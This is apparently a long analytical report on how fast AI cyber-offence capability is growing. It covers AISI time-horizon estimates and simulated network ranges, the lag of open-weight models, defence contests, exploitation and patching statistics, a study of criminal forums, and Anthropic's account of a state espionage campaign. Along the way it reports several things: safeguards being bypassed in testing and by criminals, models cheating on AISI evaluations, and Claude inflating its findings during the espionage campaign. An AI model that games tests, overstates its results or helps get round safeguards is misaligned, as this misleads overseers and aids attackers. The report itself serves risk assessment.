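The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, keeps a collection of self-contained hacking problems in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the problems and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of problem, measured in expert time, that the model would solve 80%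 of the time. (METR's best-known figures use 50%, which gives longer horizons for the same model.) AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

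The two estimates cover different periods, so the shorter doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that progress suddenly accelerated over one winter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the 8-month figure with results going back to early 2023, and calls it an upper bound. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Much of the difference may therefore come from a change of pace around the end of 2024 that became clear only later. Lyptus Research separately found a similar pattern using 291 tasks. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months from 2024, according to The Decoder.

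The faster rate doesn't depend on one unusual model. When AISI left out each model in turn, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months at the same 80% standard. A doubling time of four to six months is therefore fairly well supported for late 2024 to early 2026.

### A faster trend or a jump?

In April 2026, AISI tested two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that did much better than either trend predicted. A month later, AISI wrote that it couldn't tell whether the results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

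Horizons were hard to measure partly because the problems had become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI let it use more compute. If a model solves every problem, the test can't show whether its horizon is 12 hours or 100.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit for a known flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend. This is a fairly modest discontinuity, since the old trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026. A security team that had relied on that trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it had planned for.

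Showing whether growth has also been faster *since* the jump would take several later models measured on one scale. AISI published no new time horizon between May and late October, and its December results come from a different kind of test. Other evidence suggests that rapid growth continued, though it doesn't give a new doubling time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports a sharp rise in cyber capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that the older model had missed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said in December there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down.

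The existing doubling times also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Lyptus Research found that raising its own limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened one model's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. On tasks like these, an intelligence service or a rich gang can therefore spend more per attempt to get capabilities today that a poorer offender with the same model would have to wait most of a year for.

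Other errors push the scores up. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model gets the answer through a fault in the test instead of breaking into the target, its score rises even though the same method wouldn't work in a real attack.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end, because a real intrusion combines many skills and a short problem tests only one. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

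Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a cyber range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

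With only ten attempts per version, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If they were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded in total, the later version would get at least six of the nine almost one time in five. Its success on the second range is better evidence that it had improved. AISI points out that capability can therefore jump without a new model release, which is a problem for defenders who use release dates as their warning.

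AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

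The apparent second jump, from complete failure to complete success in one generation, may reflect steady progress, which an all-or-nothing test exaggerates. If an attack has 20 stages and a single failure ends it, a model that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts, while a model that gets through each stage 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. The harm to victims still depends on whether the attack is completed, even if the underlying improvement is steady.

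The price also fell quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while that of GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Most ransomware gangs could afford either sum, so access to the model matters far more than the cost of running it.

AISI had expected the range to last much longer. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year. This weakens the argument that gradual growth gives warning. AISI tests some models before their release and has specialists who study the trend full time, so if its forecasts were too low, a hospital's probably were too.

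### What the ranges leave out

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of the Zero Energy result's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off one operating system protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials.

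Some of these differences make real networks harder to attack than Zero Energy, and others make them easier. Most companies have old, long-neglected systems, and Zero Energy had none. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls the results a floor because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

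The biggest gap is probably that neither range has defenders, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a team that could stop the attack. An attacker who made no technical mistakes would then succeed only 19% of the time. The success rate would be 52% if the chance of an alert were 2% per step, and 3% if it were 10%.

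A security team that works around the clock would have many hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. At a clinic whose only IT employee goes home on Friday evening, the same run could finish before noon on Saturday with no one there to notice it. The ranges are therefore a better guide to what might happen at the clinic than at a large bank.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The models that matter for most criminals are the ones they can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two of these with earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 of its short problems and ten attempts at The Last Ones.

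On the short problems, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as a closed model from five months earlier. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

The summary makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look stronger than it is. It did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model on cyber tasks even then, so it must lag the best closed models by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges, but long attacks are closer to what criminals do.

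When an open-weight model does catch up with a closed one, it costs much less to use. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the comparable closed model cost $12.50, on tasks that both solved every time. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests.

Other groups get similar numbers. Lyptus Research puts the lag at 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index and the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than its earlier figure of three. The general figure covers all kinds of benchmarks, so anyone using it to plan cyber defences would probably underestimate the time available.

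All these figures share some weaknesses. *How far behind are open models?* describes a winner's curse, where the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that got a lucky score. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky score, which makes open models' lag look longer than it is.

The post also distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. Defenders need to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier. The two gaps are about the same when progress is steady, but they can be quite different after a jump in capability.

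Suppose Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, and open-weight models stay four months behind that trend. They would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after AISI tested it. Someone testing in July 2026 would still measure a four-month lag, because they would be comparing open-weight models with models from before the jump. AISI similarly warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

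They had not done so by late July. That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder reported that K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive work without refusing. After the Zero Energy test, AISI said that open-weight models with comparable abilities might appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. A lag of 4 to 7 months after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September would put their arrival between January and April.

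### Finding flaws and repairing them

The largest controlled test of automated defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what the systems should find.

At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems together found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. At the final a year later, DARPA reported that seven systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of them. On average, a repair took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152.

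The contest shows that software can write repairs quickly and cheaply. But a flaw counted as repaired once a fix passed the organisers' tests, even if nobody had installed it. The percentages also combine all the teams' results, so no single system did as well. The final took place eight months before AISI tested Mythos Preview, so today's tools are probably much better.

The contest systems became much better at both finding and repairing flaws in a year, but attackers can use better flaw-finding too. Suppose an attacker finds flaws at the same rate as the contest systems, independently of which ones the defender finds and repairs. Out of 100 flaws, an attacker at the semifinal rate finds 37, and the defender has repaired a quarter of those, which leaves about 28. At the rates in the final, the attacker finds 77 and the defender has repaired 61% of those, which leaves about 30. If both sides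 instead find exactly the same flaws, the number left rises from 12 to 16. In either case, the defender is no safer despite finding and repairing many more flaws. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that investment by both sides may help attackers before it helps defenders, and suggests that in 2025 the defenders' gains had not yet begun to outweigh the attackers' gains.

Some benchmarks test attack and defence on the same flaws. BountyBench, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in 2025, uses 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to about $30,000. An AI agent must either find a flaw without being told about it, or exploit or repair one that the researchers have described. The best agents repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5%, but found only 12.5%.

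On the benchmark, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them, while agents the researchers built themselves were more evenly balanced. This is mildly encouraging for defenders. But finding flaws was harder than repairing or exploiting them, and both attackers and defenders need to do it. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show that newer models are much better at finding flaws, which benefits whichever side looks first and acts on what it finds.

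Developers also defend against misuse by making their models refuse to help criminals. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and says that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request. But AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

### Attacking agents against defending agents

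Few researchers have set AI attackers against AI defenders. In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 contests in which agents tried to protect one machine and break into another. The defenders repaired a flaw 54% of the time, and the attackers got in 28% of the time, so defence seemed clearly ahead.

The defenders' lead disappeared under a more realistic standard. They succeeded only 24% of the time when the machine also had to keep providing its normal service, and 15% when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Neither result differed significantly from the attackers' 28%. Lohn made the same point about faulty updates, arguing that a defence isn't much use if it stops the business from operating.

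Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a trial with better results for defenders. When the company's automated defender changed the network's settings during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, so in some setups the attackers still succeeded more often than they failed. The company also has an interest in this result because it promotes its own AI security software. The result still supports the idea that an active defender can greatly change the outcome, which makes the lack of one in AISI's cyber ranges more important. AISI says it is adding active defences to future tests.

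### Does AI help human attackers?

All the attack tests so far measure what AI can do by itself. The risk from individual offenders also depends on how much AI adds to what they can do. The best way to measure this is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI and who gets only the usual tools.

No published trial of this kind seems to exist for cyberattacks, with either novices or experts. The closest is probably Meta's 2024 study in *CyberSecEval 3*. Its 62 volunteers, half of them experts, tried one hacking exercise without AI and then another with Meta's Llama 3 model. The model made no statistically significant difference to either group's performance. Everyone used the AI second, so practice could have affected the result. Llama 3 is also far weaker than current models. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

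In an AISI study of this kind in biology, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with people who had only the internet (presumably a 95% interval of 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differed by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out.

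The biology result can't replace a cyber trial, because the two kinds of work are so different. A cyber novice may not need to learn anything if an agent does the whole job, in which case the tests of autonomous models already measure most of what matters. A fraud ring, however, still has to choose victims, move money and avoid the police, and a model's score on hacking problems is weak evidence of how much it helps with any of these. In early 2026, AISI described a method for testing how text models can assist with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime, but it tests the help a model offers, and some people would fail even with good help.

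### Is attack improving faster than defence?

The tests measure how fast attack is improving but provide little evidence of how fast defence is. AISI and Lyptus have each tracked attacking ability over several years and many models. The AI Cyber Challenge compared defensive systems only twice, a year apart and on different flaws, while BountyBench and the contests between agents each cover a single point in time. There is therefore no doubling time for defence to compare with the one for attack.

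The tests do allow a rough estimate of how the lead of defenders with frontier models over criminals with open-weight ones has changed. If horizons double every 4.7 months, open-weight models' lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 meant frontier models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. With the later lag of 4 to 7 months, this falls to between 1.8 and 2.8 times. A bank with the best models therefore lost part of its lead and about a third of its time to prepare. The jump in April 2026 probably restored some of that lead and time, but only for organisations with access to the new models.

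A better test would use the same generation of models on both sides, include a service that the defender has to keep running, and repeat the contest every time new models appear. If attackers won more often with each generation, attack would be improving faster than defence. AISI could run a similar test once its ranges have active defenders. It would still have to decide how quickly its simulated company installs a repair, which depends on how real companies behave.

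## Field observation of attacks and repairs

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking problems AI can solve doubles every 4.7 months, which is about sixfold growth in a year. Counts of real attacks have grown much more slowly, and some haven't grown at all. But most of these counts end before the jump in capability in April 2026, and investigators often can't tell whether an intruder used AI.

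### From disclosure to attack

A newly disclosed software flaw usually gets an entry in CVE, a public list that defenders use to track what they need to fix. Security companies and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keep catalogues of the flaws that attackers have used. Comparing a flaw's dates in CVE and in these catalogues shows roughly how long defenders had to fix it before attackers used it.

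Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has published such figures since the late 2010s. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives an average time to exploitation of 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, when Mandiant analysed 138 flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of minus seven days for 2025, which means that attackers were using a flaw, on average, a week before the software's maker released a fix.

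The drop from 63 days to 32 came before criminals had ChatGPT, so AI can't explain it, though AI could have contributed to the later part of the fall. The average also mixes zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before a fix exists, with attacks on organisations that haven't yet installed an available fix. According to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*, zero-days made up 70% of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample, compared with about 60% in earlier years.

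Suppose attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the fix is released, and other flaws an average of 23 days after. If 60% of the flaws are zero-days, the overall average is about three days before the fix. If 70% are, it is about seven days before, although no attacker has become faster. Installing fixes sooner protects a hospital from attacks that come after the fix is released, but not from those that come before.

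The security company VulnCheck has a larger sample and less dramatic results. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them by the day the CVE entry came out, up from 23.6% in 2024. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share fell to 23.4% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Not all flaws exploited this early are zero-days, because a CVE entry sometimes appears after a public warning about the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

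Another of VulnCheck's figures does suggest that attackers sped up. The median time from CVE entry to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the ages of the flaws show where the change came from:

| Age of the flaw at first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 days | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| 32 days to a year | 25.8% | 31.5% |
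| One to two years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than two years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The share that attackers used within a month hardly changed. The median fell mostly because fewer very old flaws joined the list.

The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure was also flat, at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in similar periods of 2024 and 2025. New CVE entries rose 45% over the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. If AI let attackers turn most disclosures into working attacks, the two numbers should have risen at similar rates. But evidence of exploitation often arrives late, so the 2026 figures will probably grow.

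VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. This is weak evidence for VulnCheck's view that the danger has been overhyped. Many of these flaws came from researchers who were trying to get them fixed, and their success may be why attackers haven't used more of them.

Other catalogues give different totals. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited flaws, while CISA counts 82 and VulnCheck 495. Rapid7 (2026), which counts only severe flaws, found that the number exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Recording practices also affect the totals. VulnCheck links much of the increase in its count since 2024 to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale.

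Crime can also speed up greatly without AI. Some gangs specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to other gangs, which carry out the ransomware attacks. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the gangs cooperate better, with the first gang now often installing the second gang's tools during the break-in.

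### How fast organisations repair their systems

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. In 31% of them, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw, making this the most common starting point for the first time. In Mandiant's investigations the share was flat, at 33% in 2024 (Google Cloud, 2025) and 32% in 2025. The two firms' data cover different victims, and Verizon's sample nearly doubled from 12,195 breaches in the previous edition (ASIS International, 2025), so some of the rise in Verizon's figure could come from the change in sample.

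Verizon also studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which are the ones they have most reason to fix. In 2025 the organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Much of the repair data came from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than a billion repair records over four years. Each record is one instance of a flaw, such as a particular unrepaired server. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after the flaw entered CISA's catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or roughly 47 million instances, had no prospect of repair in the near future.

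The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. Based on these figures, organisations closed about 216 million instances within four weeks in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%. The number still open after four weeks rose from about 80 million to about 184 million.

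Verizon's 26% and Qualys's 9% can both be right, even though Verizon's figure looks much worse. If a flaw affects 14 of a company's computers, and each independently has a 9% chance of never getting the fix, the company will fix all 14 only about 27% of the time. That is close to Verizon's figure, and an intruder may need only one unfixed computer.

These records allow a rough check of the exposure formula, which earlier used invented values of 20% for the share of systems never repaired and three months for the repair half-life. If 9% of instances are never repaired and 35% are still open after 28 days, the half-life of the rest is about 15 days. If the same 9% applies to 2024, the half-life for that year is 12 days. With either half-life, a four-month head start for defenders would leave about 9% of systems exposed, instead of the 52% calculated earlier, and a longer head start would hardly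 help. This estimate is probably too optimistic for most flaws, because flaws in CISA's catalogue get unusual attention and the records cover organisations that pay someone to look for unrepaired systems.

Other weaknesses take much longer to fix. In Verizon's data on suppliers' cloud accounts, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. VulnCheck notes that CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, which few organisations seem close to achieving.

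Verizon announced in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that attackers were using AI to shrink the time for defence "from months to mere hours". But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organisations' inability to keep up with repairs than on AI. The researchers' explanation fits the repair records better. The window may be hours for some flaws, but that isn't typical of a list on which the median flaw took 80 days to show evidence of exploitation.

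The repair records matter more for takeoff speed than the attack records. Verizon suggests that the repair records may show a limit on any process that depends on people to assess flaws, approve changes and schedule restarts. If so, AI that writes fixes faster won't help much until organisations also let it install them. Meanwhile, AI that finds flaws faster will add to the queue of repairs. Verizon's data ended before the 45% rise in CVE entries in early 2026. Qualys has a commercial reason to argue for automated repair, but its figures support the argument.

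### What attacks cost

Losses have risen, but more slowly than AI's test results. Verizon (2026) puts the insurable loss in cyber claims at roughly $60,000 in 2019 and around $100,000 in 2024, an increase of about 11% a year. Much of that period predates AI that could help with an intrusion, and inflation accounts for part of the rise.

Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 44%. But 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Security Point Break (2026) warns against reading this as a decline, since gangs can still sell the data they steal or use it for further extortion.

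Loss estimates depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, and ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports an average cost about 60 times Verizon's insurance figure. Neither figure includes fraud against individuals, such as a pensioner sending her savings to a caller with a cloned voice, which may be where AI has added most to crime so far.

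### What criminals want from AI

Criminals' own conversations give a more direct view of adoption. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied forum discussions from January to July 2025. A company that monitors criminal forums gave them access to its archive, and its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads about malicious uses of AI. They reviewed a summary of each and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They left out threads about sexual images, supposed investment bots and bare lists of free tools, then classified the rest by hand.

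The most common subject was how to use ordinary commercial AI for crime. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal products, and DeepSeek, an open-weight model, in 17. Contributors discussed how to get past safeguards more often than how to use the models well. Some traded in stolen access, and one seller offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google subscription for $80 each.

They had more ideas for fraud than for hacking. They discussed rehearsing a con with a chatbot, having AI phone victims in a familiar local accent, and letting agents negotiate with ransomware victims. Several experienced contributors thought that AI still wrote poor malicious code and that only people who already knew how to write such code could make it work.

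Many also distrusted AI built specifically for criminals. The threads mentioned 27 such products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced users dismissed several as scams, or as ordinary chatbots sold at a higher price with their safeguards bypassed. A product might also contain a back door that let its maker take whatever the buyer had stolen.

Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the coded material, and half of those were doubts about whether it was useful at all. Others were about exposure, as contributors generally assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. One advised colleagues to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in an investigator's office.

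In 2025, offenders therefore had to choose between the most capable models, whose developers monitored their use, and private models on their own computers, which contributors complained were far weaker. AISI's tests suggest that this choice has since become easier, because by July 2026 the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best monitored models on cyber tasks. As open-weight models improve, offenders can avoid monitoring while giving up less capability.

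Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity in the first half of 2025. They caution that some contributors were probably security analysts or police in disguise, and that skilled criminals have good reason not to share what works. The AI search tool may also have missed threads full of slang. The study is therefore better evidence of what ordinary forum users believed than of what the most capable gangs could do.

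Little other research exists to compare it with. Dupont and colleagues found no criminology articles among the 1,366 references in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. They mention an MIT Sloan report's claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, which security professionals quickly debunked. They take more seriously a finding by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that AI tools substantially increase the scale and profits of online scams. This is consistent with the views of the forum users, who expected AI to be more useful for fraud than for malware.

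### What AI developers see

AI companies can observe misuse that victims and researchers cannot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the user's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

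Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About two-thirds sought to develop malware, while only 6.5% used the model to move between computers in a network they had broken into. In the second half of the year, use shifted somewhat from building tools towards working inside victims' systems. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, which suggests that users don't have to be experts to do something dangerous with AI.

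Better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. For it to explain the whole increase, with no change in the real mix of users, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier users relative to low-risk ones. That is possible in a year when the company was improving its monitoring, but it would be a large change. The analysis also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a high score means the use was worrying, not that an attack succeeded.

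Verizon's breach report has similar findings on AI, but Security Point Break explains that they come from Anthropic's enforcement data on 793 malicious users, so they aren't independent confirmation. The typical user sought help with 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the malware work involved techniques that were rare in existing malware, so AI mostly helped people do familiar things. Verizon's researchers warned that this assessment "might be obsolete" by publication, according to TechTarget.

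Google also sees attacks from the victims' side, through Mandiant. Kutscher describes malware that queries a language model while it runs, and other malware that searches a victim's computer for AI tools to exploit. But he writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

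Threat reports from any developer, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have the same selection problem. A company can observe only its own users, and it reports only the misuse it detects. If a fraud ring switches from Claude to a downloaded model, it disappears from Anthropic's figures even if it commits just as much fraud. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that safeguards are working or that offenders have moved elsewhere.

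### Why harm has lagged behind capability

*Slow adoption* fits the forum study best. Dupont and colleagues use a standard theory of how innovations spread, in which the first 2.5% of a population are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters and the next 34% wait for proof that the innovation works. If criminals followed this pattern, the share using AI could rise from 16% to 50% without any improvement in the models. Faster growth in capability would at first widen the gap between what AI can do and what criminals do with it. The gap could close quickly once a few gangs were visibly making money, so defenders could infer little about the danger from the quiet period before that.

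Another possibility is that criminals never lacked the skills AI provides. A gang that can break in through any of 47 million unrepaired instances doesn't gain much from AI that finds new flaws. It still has to choose victims who can pay, persuade them to pay, and launder the money. If these tasks are what limit crime, faster progress in AI hacking will add little until AI makes them easier too. The first sign of that would probably be more victims per gang, with the same methods.

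*Effective safeguards* would also keep harm low. Forum users complained that Claude was hard to misuse, and some looked for more permissive models. But safeguards can't explain much of the gap in 2025, when models without them were still weak. They have mattered more since April 2026, because the strongest models remain behind their developers' controls. If safeguards are now the main restraint, harm should rise soon after somebody publishes an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. If the lag between frontier models and open-weight models that match them stays the same, faster growth at the frontier would bring each such release sooner.

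*Poor detection* may also hide some of the harm, most plausibly in espionage. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days before victims discovered espionage in 2025, and some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Hidden harm is less plausible in mass crime, where victims notice missing money even if they don't know that the thieves used AI. Undetected use of AI also wouldn't explain why attackers exploited no more flaws within a month of disclosure than before, unless most of the extra attacks went unnoticed too.

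Slow adoption and limits other than skill together explain most of what the records show for 2025. Fraud against individuals is the main exception, since the company data exclude it and the limited evidence from Chainalysis points to a real effect.

Faster growth would also make the records less useful as a warning. The typical breach in Verizon's report was about a year old when the report came out in May 2026. At AISI's estimated rate, the longest hacking problem AI could reliably solve had grown about sixfold in that year. If the doubling time fell to three months, that length would grow sixteenfold in the year between a typical breach and its appearance in the statistics.

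## Case reports of state and criminal use and of staged release

Individual cases often become public months before they appear in yearly statistics. They also show what people knew at the time, how long they had to act on it, and what they did.

### A state espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese government sponsors. It had already seen two warning signs. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown AI's cyber capabilities doubling in six months. In June, it had also found an intruder using Claude inside victims' networks, though people still directed that work closely. The September campaign, about three months later, was much more automated.

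Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, two months after detecting the campaign, so most other defenders had no chance to prepare.

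The report's best-known claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Several outside security researchers doubted this. Anthropic had not published any of the technical traces that would let others look for the group in their own records. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, asked why attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

The percentage also depends on how one measures work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes; in another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5% of the work. But they used those minutes to approve the break-in and decide what to steal, and they had chosen the victims beforehand. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or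 presented public information as an important discovery.

GTG-1002 used a commercial model and mostly free, widely available hacking tools, so it faced no diffusion lag. Anthropic could stop the group because it monitors how customers use Claude. It couldn't have stopped the group if they had used a Chinese developer's model. A year later, in September 2026, Anthropic named 37 groups in a single report on misuse.

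### Extortion with AI agents

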